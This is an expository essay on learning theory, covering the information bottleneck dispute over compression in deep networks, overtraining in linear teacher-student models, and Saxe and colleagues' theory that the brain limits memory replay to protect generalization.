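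Researchers can also get a finite value by assuming noise in the hidden units, but this is just as arbitrary. For example, a linear network with weights of 1 and 1 gives the same output for every input as one with weights of 10 and 0.1, so the two generalize identically. If we assume noise with a variance of 1 in the hidden unit, that unit carries 0.5 bits of information about a standard normal input in the first network and 3.3 bits in the second. This undermines the hope of comparing architectures by the number of bits they carry about the input.

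### Compression and generalization come apart

Even an arbitrary measure could be useful if it predicted generalization. Saxe and colleagues tested this with deep linear networks in the teacher-student setting, where they could calculate both the true error and, for a given level of assumed noise, the exact information. One network generalized well and barely overtrained, while another, with as many training examples as inputs, overtrained badly. Neither compressed, and their information about the input changed similarly during training.

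They also trained the original tanh network on only 30% of the data, and it overtrained modestly while continuing to compress. Since the tanh and ReLU networks in the first experiment had both generalized well, networks can do well or badly whether or not they compress. These results show that compression is neither a general requirement for good performance nor a guarantee of it, though it could still help on some tasks. Saxe and colleagues note that all the inputs in their linear experiments varied equally, whereas in real tasks the inputs that vary most may also be the most relevant.

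The theory still has a good intuition behind it, that a network has to ignore inputs that are pure noise. Saxe and colleagues tested this by giving a linear network 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that didn't. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, but information about the 30 relevant inputs rose strongly, and the total showed no compression phase. The network discarded the irrelevant information while it was fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards, so a measure of total information would miss it.

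### Compression without randomness

Full-batch gradient descent involves no randomness, so if random wandering caused compression, a network trained this way shouldn't compress. Saxe and colleagues found that tanh networks compressed about as much with full-batch training as with stochastic training, and that ReLU networks didn't compress with either method. This is their clearest result because compression occurred without its proposed cause.

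They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random wandering spreads out the weights that different training runs would reach, but the information in a layer depends on how uncertain the input remains given the activity of one network with one set of weights. There is no general reason why maximizing uncertainty about the weights should also maximize uncertainty about the input.

The gradients did shift from agreement to disagreement, but this happened in every network Saxe and his colleagues examined, including ReLU networks that didn't compress and even a linear chain of three neurons. Near the lowest error, the average gradient has to approach zero, while individual examples still pull the weights in different directions.

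### The originators' reply

The argument began on the public forum OpenReview while the paper was still under review, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck*. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a response titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and gave an example of a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues ran further tests with two more sophisticated estimators and still found no compression in their ReLU networks. Noshad and colleagues later applied their own estimator to the disputed ReLU case and found both phases.

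A ReLU network that compresses disproves the claim that ReLU networks never do, but it doesn't show that compression is a general feature of deep learning. The conference version of Saxe's paper, *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018), said that ReLU "does not exhibit a compression phase". The journal version added "under standard training procedures", and its discussion says only that functions like ReLU "do not always compress".

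Saxe and colleagues also argued that better estimators can't settle the dispute. An estimator approximates a quantity that already has a definite value. In a network without noise, the mutual information is infinite or constant, so researchers first have to choose the bins or the noise. In their linear networks, for example, Saxe and colleagues could calculate the mutual information exactly once they had chosen the noise.

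By 2021 the evidence was mixed. Lorenzen and colleagues, drawing on the review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), list six empirical studies that observed compression, six that didn't and nine with mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv himself co-wrote one of the six that didn't observe it, a study of infinitely wide networks.

### Networks in which information can really be lost

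One way to avoid this problem is to study networks in which the information is finite without any added assumption. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) added random noise to every hidden unit as part of the network's normal operation. A small amount of noise had little effect on accuracy. On handwritten digits, networks with and without it both made about 50 errors on the validation set.

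Goldfeld and colleagues found that a noisy version of the original tanh network did compress, because inputs from the same class moved closer together in the hidden layers until the noise made them hard to tell apart. They also showed that the binned measure follows this clustering in networks without noise. The 2017 experiment had therefore detected a real change in how the representations were arranged, not in how much information they contained.

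This explanation also corrects Saxe's account, because flattening at both ends is only one cause of clustering. A linear version of the network compressed too, partly because its layers become narrower. Goldfeld and colleagues also found compression in a two-neuron example they built with leaky ReLU, which doesn't flatten at either end, although they chose its starting weights to illustrate the effect. Ordinary ReLU versions of the full network showed almost no compression.

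On generalization, their evidence agrees with Saxe's. They trained a second tanh network with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthogonal, so that few units reached the flat parts of tanh. This network showed almost no compression, yet its test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the network without the penalty, which did compress. In the network without the penalty, the error measure on test data eventually began to rise while two layers were still compressing.

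Lorenzen and colleagues trained quantized networks, in which each unit's activity can take only a small number of values. The bins are then part of the network, because each layer passes only the rounded values to the next, and the information can be calculated exactly. On the original task, the output layer compressed in every experiment. Of the hidden layers, only the last compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. They conclude that the 2017 result wasn't just an artefact of binning, but that the critics were right that some networks have no compression phase.

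*Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* raises a different difficulty, which concerns tasks where the input fully determines the label, as in many classification problems. It shows that the layers of an accurate classifier then can't show the strict trade-off between compression and prediction that the theory had proposed. If the last layer predicts the label almost perfectly, every earlier layer must already contain nearly all the information about it, so a layer that keeps more of the input gains almost nothing in prediction.

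None of this refutes the bottleneck as a principle for designing networks. Saxe and colleagues say that their results concern one attempt to connect the bottleneck with ordinary deep learning, and that it could still lead to new training methods for noisy or quantised networks. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), describes one such method, the variational information bottleneck, which Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2016. The network turns each input into a randomised representation, and training penalises an estimate of how much that representation depends on the input. This penalty causes the compression, so the method doesn't depend on whether ordinary training compresses by itself.

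### Compression in language models

The original experiments used networks with a few dozen units. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for the two phases in OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers publish versions saved during training. The models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters first gained information about the input and output text, then slowly lost information about the input. The 7-billion model switched phases at about the time its prediction error stopped falling quickly. The 1-billion model went through the first phase but then drifted slowly away from the theoretical optimum.

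This is the best evidence so far that a fitting phase followed by a compression phase can occur in large practical networks. The pattern isn't universal, since the smallest model lacked it. When Conklin and colleagues measured information about longer stretches of text, the larger model also differed from the original theory by losing information about the output as well as the input. They suggest that this is because input and output are both samples of the same kind of text.

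Their evidence on generalization is correlational. Across 47 language models, they divided each model's information about the output by its information about the input. This ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with scores on six benchmarks. The models' information about which of two answers people prefer was a stronger predictor, with a correlation of 0.76. Better training data or methods could raise both the ratio and the scores, so the correlation doesn't show that compression causes good performance. The study also doesn't test whether randomness in training causes compression.

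The measurement also needs care. Conklin and colleagues compare the direction of each internal representation with a set of random directions and assign it partly to each, a softer form of binning. They say the result is useful for comparing models but isn't the true entropy of the models' representations. Goldfeld's finding suggests that a falling value may reflect clustering rather than a loss of information.

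That reading would help reconcile the result with *What do your logits know?* (2026), which points to evidence that even the late layers of language models contain very rich information. The paper also notes that the models have residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward alongside its output and tend to inhibit compression. On that reading, a model could group similar pieces of text more tightly during training and still keep the details that distinguish them.

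## Replay, and what theory can do for neuroscience and AI

A learner with noisy data has to avoid learning the noise. Saxe and his collaborators applied this idea to the brain, proposing that it should limit how much it learns from replaying some memories, because too much replay would teach it chance details of past experience. The proposal came from a calculation of when overtraining is worst.

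### When overtraining is worst

Overtraining does most of its damage along directions in which the training inputs barely vary. Advani and Saxe calculated how common these weak directions are in a single-layer linear network with random inputs. Let $\alpha$ be the number of training examples divided by the number of inputs. In a very large network, the weakest direction in which the inputs vary at all has strength

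$$\lambda_{\min} = (\sqrt{\alpha} - 1)^2$$

This is 0.17 when there are twice as many examples as inputs, and 0.09 when there are half as many. It is zero when there are as many examples as inputs, and the inputs then vary very little along many directions. The student needs very large weights to fit the data along those directions, and most of what it fits there is noise.

When there are fewer training examples than input dimensions, the training data don't vary along some directions. Gradient descent never changes the weights along those directions, so the student misses part of the rule but also picks up no noise there. Advani and Saxe call these directions a "frozen subspace". The initial weights in it remain after training, which is another reason to start with small ones.

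The table applies their formulas to the earlier example, with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.2. It leaves out the noise in the new examples, which no student can predict. An untrained student with all its weights at zero would have an error of 1.

| Examples per input | Error after training to the end | Lowest achievable error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 0.40 |
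| 1 | No upper limit | 0.36 |
| 1.1 | 2.00 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Extra data can therefore increase the error of a student that trains to the end. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 examples per input nearly triples the error. Stopping training at the right moment removes this peak in error. Advani and Saxe found that, at the same noise level, early stopping came within about 3% of the best possible error.

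The right moment depends on how noisy the data are. Along a direction of strength $\lambda$, the error is lowest at

$$t = \frac{\tau}{\lambda}\ln\left(1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}\right)$$

For $\lambda = 1$, that is $0.4\tau$ if the signal is half as strong as the noise, $1.8\tau$ if it is five times as strong, and $3.9\tau$ if it is fifty times as strong. Without noise, the student should never stop.

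### From training data to memories

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records individual experiences quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly. According to complementary learning systems theory, which Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland updated in 2016, an intelligent agent needs both kinds of learning, and the hippocampus trains the neocortex by replaying stored experiences.

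The abstract of Saxe's February 2019 Cambridge talk contains an early version of his contribution. It compares a learner that uses each experience once with one that stores its experiences and replays them, for instance during sleep. The two do about equally well when experience is abundant, but replay can be "decisively better" when experience is scarce. The abstract mentions only this benefit, but by November Brain Inspired's notes to the interview referred to "when replay is appropriate (and when it's not)".

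The mathematics of overtraining implies that too much replay could do harm, because stored memories are a fixed batch of data and each replay is another pass through it. In Brain Inspired's 2021 episode, Fitzgerald recalled debating with Saxe whether memory researchers had noticed this danger. Earlier models of the two memory systems had mostly used perfectly reliable relationships, for which more replay can only help.

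### Teacher, student and notebook

Sun, Advani and colleagues, including Saxe and Fitzgerald, turned the idea into a full model in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (2023). A teacher network represents the environment and produces noisy examples. A linear student network with 100 inputs and one output represents the neocortex. The third network, the notebook, represents the hippocampus. It is a Hopfield network, which stores patterns and can recover a whole pattern from part of one.

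Each experience activates the student's inputs and output, and the notebook links this activity to a random pattern of its own in a single step. Later, when the teacher is inactive, the notebook settles into one of its stored patterns and recreates the student activity from the original experience. The student compares its prediction with the replayed output and adjusts its weights by gradient descent.

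In the main simulations the notebook held 100 memories, the same as the number of inputs to the student, which is the ratio at which overtraining is worst. When the teacher had no noise, replay kept improving both the student's recall of old examples and its predictions about new ones. When the signal was four times as strong as the noise, recall kept improving but the predictions eventually got worse. When the noise was twenty times as strong as the signal, replay did more harm than good almost from the start. The notebook recalled everything accurately throughout but generalized poorly, because with 100 inputs a new experience is nearly always far from every stored one.

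Sun and colleagues therefore propose that the brain stops transferring a memory to the neocortex when further transfer would harm generalization. Replay had the largest advantage over learning from each experience once when the student had as many weights as there were memories, so a brain that benefits greatly from replay also most needs to limit it.

The replayed memories don't have to be accurate. Sun said in 2021 that when he used a small notebook, which mixed up its memories, the student recalled the originals better than the notebook did. His colleagues suspected a bug, so he tried random notebook activity, and the student still learned. Linearity helps explain this. If two examples obey the same linear rule, so does their sum, so a blend of memories is still a valid example of the rule. Blending may break a nonlinear rule such as "exactly one of the two".

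### Which memories stay in the hippocampus

In the standard theory of consolidation, memories start in the hippocampus and eventually move completely to the neocortex. Damage to the hippocampus should then erase recent memories and spare old ones. Some patients fit this pattern. According to *Human brain activity and functional connectivity associated with verbal long-term memory consolidation*, people with damage restricted to the hippocampus could still retrieve memories several years old. But *Memory consolidation from a reinforcement learning perspective* cites studies in which hippocampal damage impaired memory of both old and recent episodes.

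In 2021, Saxe used the example of the patient H.M., who lost his hippocampus and nearby tissue in an operation. H.M. knew where his father came from and that people have trees at Christmas, but he couldn't describe any particular Christmas. When the psychologist Suzanne Corkin asked for a memory of his mother, he answered that she was just his mother.

Sun and colleagues explain such differences by predictability. In their model, damage to the notebook spares old memories of predictable relationships because the student has had time to learn them. Memories of unpredictable relationships stay in the notebook, so damage erases them regardless of age. If the student already knew a relationship well, damage has no effect. The standard theory, simulated in the same model, always produces the first pattern.

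In other theories, some memories also stay in the hippocampus permanently, but usually because they are detailed. Sun and colleagues distinguish detail from predictability. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is arbitrary but completely reliable, so it should move to the neocortex. If a girl spends a day at a lake and her father's shirt happens to match the strawberries, she may remember this but shouldn't learn to expect it, so the memory should stay in the hippocampus. Predictability also differs from frequency, so the theory predicts that the brain should transfer a rare remark from a wise source more readily than frequent misinformation.

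This requires the brain to estimate predictability, and a listener asked in 2021 how it could. Saxe replied that the theory assumed an oracle that knew the answer. In their 2023 paper, Sun and colleagues suggested that the brain could hold back some memories from training and stop training when its predictions about them got worse, or it could use the speed of early learning as a clue, since predictable relationships are faster to learn. They doubt that the brain literally does the first, because it would mean never learning from some memories.

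### Evidence for the replay theory

Sun described suggestive experiments in 2021 in which researchers gave rodents shocks in one cage and put them in a similar one two weeks later. About half froze in the second cage too. In those animals, the memory of the original cage no longer depended on the hippocampus, while in the animals that could tell the cages apart, it still did. This fits the prediction that transfer out of the hippocampus and generalization occur together.

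This support is weak, though, because the animals all had the same kind of experience. Sun suggested that they had judged its predictability differently, perhaps by attending to different features of the cage. But if we infer each animal's judgement from its later behaviour, the theory can explain either outcome. Sun and colleagues call the match with past experiments "intriguing but inconclusive", because nobody yet knows how to measure predictability in any given experiment.

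A direct test would vary how reliable a relationship is, while keeping its frequency and emotional importance the same, and measure how much the memory depends on the hippocampus. In its announcement of the paper, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute described tests as upcoming. Saxe had said in 2021 that whether anyone would test the theory was one of the things keeping him up at night, because many experiments he had helped plan had come to nothing.

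Counting replay events wouldn't be enough. Sun pointed out that replay has other functions, so the brain might keep replaying an unpredictable memory while preventing the neocortex from learning from it. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* instead attributes replay to associations between experiences and their contexts, which form faster for more salient experiences. Both accounts could be true. Salience might determine which experiences the hippocampus keeps and replays, while predictability determines what the neocortex learns from them.

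Recent work also complicates the division between notebook and student. Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, review growing evidence that the hippocampus extracts regularities across experiences. They discuss a model in which one hippocampal pathway stores separate episodes and another learns what the episodes have in common. If that is right, a memory can depend on the hippocampus and still be predictable, which would make the test described above harder to interpret. The principle of limiting replay might still hold, since it applies to any fast learner that trains a slow one.

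### Whether results from simple networks carry over

In 2021, Saxe described the plan behind this work, which is to first look for insights into deep networks on their own terms, as a physicist or computer scientist would, and then turn the ones that last into hypotheses for experiments. Replay is one example. In the abstract of an MIT seminar, Saxe gives another, in which the learning dynamics of deep networks account for how individual mice change strategy as they learn a visual task over several weeks.

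The plan works only if results from networks simple enough to solve also hold for more complicated ones. Advani and Saxe tested this with ReLU networks. A teacher network with 15 inputs and 30 hidden units produced 300 noisy examples for student networks to learn from. They first trained only the students' output weights. As the linear theory predicts, overtraining was worst in students with about 300 hidden units, or one trainable weight per example. With early stopping, the best student was the largest they tried, with 16,326 hidden units, while without it the best had about 60.

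When Advani and Saxe then trained both layers, the peak moved to about 19 hidden units, where the number of weights again equals the number of examples. The error at the peak levelled off at a high value, whereas the linear theory predicts that it grows without limit. The same general pattern appeared when the networks learned to tell handwritten 7s from 9s, but the peak was less distinct, partly because they could run only 5,000 passes through the data.

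The theory also helps to explain why large networks generalize well from real data even though they are flexible enough to memorize completely random labels. In Advani and Saxe's simulations, a network with 16,326 hidden units could fit nearly random labels perfectly. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, the same network generalized better than any smaller one, even without early stopping. It had more weights, but most directions were frozen, and the data varied enough along the rest to limit the noise it absorbed. Standard bounds based on a network's capacity to memorize predict that larger networks will generalize worse.

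The results are good evidence that the qualitative pattern persists in nonlinear networks, but these networks had only one hidden layer, so the pattern may not hold in a large language model. Sun and colleagues leave for future work the kind of learning that language models do from a few examples in a prompt.

Another way to analyse nonlinear networks uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear for any fixed set of active units. Saxe and Sodhani's neural race reduction treats learning as a race between pathways through such a network. According to *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, their theory and experiments show that when a network could solve a problem in several ways, the fastest to learn tends to dominate. The solution for deep linear networks suggests why this could favour general rules. A pathway that serves many examples receives a stronger combined signal than one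 that serves a few, so it grows sooner and leaves less error for the others to correct.

Each result still needs its own test. The information bottleneck dispute showed that a result from a simple model can reflect a general principle or a peculiarity of that model, and we can't tell which from the mathematics alone.

### What psychology and neuroscience have given AI

When Saxe argued in 2021 that AI needs neuroscience, he began with history. He told Brain Inspired that a psychologist, Frank Rosenblatt, wrote the first paper on the perceptron, an early neural network. Another psychologist, David Rumelhart, was the first author of the paper on backpropagation, the method that calculates how each weight in a deep network affects the error. Neuroscientists kept working on convolutional networks, whose design resembles the visual system, when most of the field had little interest in them. Their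 work drew Saxe to deep learning as a graduate student.

The history shows that the study of minds and brains has produced ideas that AI later relied on. It is weaker evidence for the value of mathematical theory, because Rosenblatt and Rumelhart contributed methods that worked, and explanations of why they worked came later or are still missing. It also can't show whether studying the brain will produce more ideas of this kind.

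Saxe therefore predicted that the AI systems of 2021 would "hit roadblocks" and that researchers would again look to the brain to get past them. He cited causal reasoning and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, as problems that cognitive scientists had pointed out first. Many of his peers shared his doubts. In Brain Inspired's *BI 100.3 Special* (2021), 25 past guests, including Saxe, discussed whether larger versions of existing systems could reach human-level AI, and the vast majority said no.

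Middlebrooks raised the obvious objection that by the time neuroscience had something to offer, AI would be too advanced for it to matter. Saxe accepted that the benefits might take many years, and imagined today's theoretical neuroscience having an effect in 50. A prediction that distant is hard to refute, and it gives an AI company little reason to wait. The replay work led him to a modest suggestion for AI, that a system which keeps learning and stores its own examples will have to regulate how much it replays them.

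### Whether AI could do the theory itself

Saxe also reported a more radical objection from AI researchers, who had asked him why he did mathematical theory at all, since they would eventually build a "theory prover" that would do it and explain the results to him. He answered that only time would tell.

Part of that forecast has come true. By late 2026, AI models had settled several mathematical problems open for decades. Theorists who contribute mainly by proving difficult statements can no longer assume that a machine couldn't prove them.

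But mathematicians had already stated those problems, and much of the work in Saxe's theories lies in formulating the problem. The formula for how random inputs vary dates from 1967, and statisticians had long known about overfitting. The new step in the replay theory was to treat the contents of the hippocampus as a fixed and noisy training set. The theory also required deciding that a linear student was enough and that the biology of neurons could be left out. A proof checker can confirm what follows from these choices, but only experiments can show whether they describe a brain.

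AI may also learn to make such choices well, and Saxe's argument doesn't rule this out. But solving problems that people have already posed isn't direct evidence that it will. If AI did propose good models, theorists would have less to do, but neuroscientists would still need to run slow experiments to decide between them.

Tomaso Poggio has worked on theories of learning in brains and machines for decades. In Brain Inspired's *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio* (2026), he compares AI today with electricity between 1800, when Volta invented the battery, and 1864, when Maxwell published his equations. Engineers built motors and generators during that time without knowing what electricity was. The comparison supports the value of theory but counts against the idea that progress depends on it. Poggio said he partly regretted his habit of waiting for a theory before building applications.

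He still hopes for a theory, but expects it to be less complete than Maxwell's and closer to the double helix in biology, a principle that explains a great deal without predicting everything. His candidate is that any task a computer can perform efficiently breaks down into simple functions of a few variables each, which would explain why networks need depth. Such a principle would leave open whether training can find a compact solution. In Nye and Saxe's experiments with parity, training often failed to find one that they knew existed.

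Poggio also suggested that AI might develop the theory instead of us, and that we might not be able to understand it. The "theory prover" objection doesn't address this possibility. Neuroscientists could still test the theory's predictions, for example about which memories hippocampal damage would erase. But Saxe said he prefers the simplest models partly because "it's easier to get one's head around" them, and a theory no one could understand would lack that advantage.
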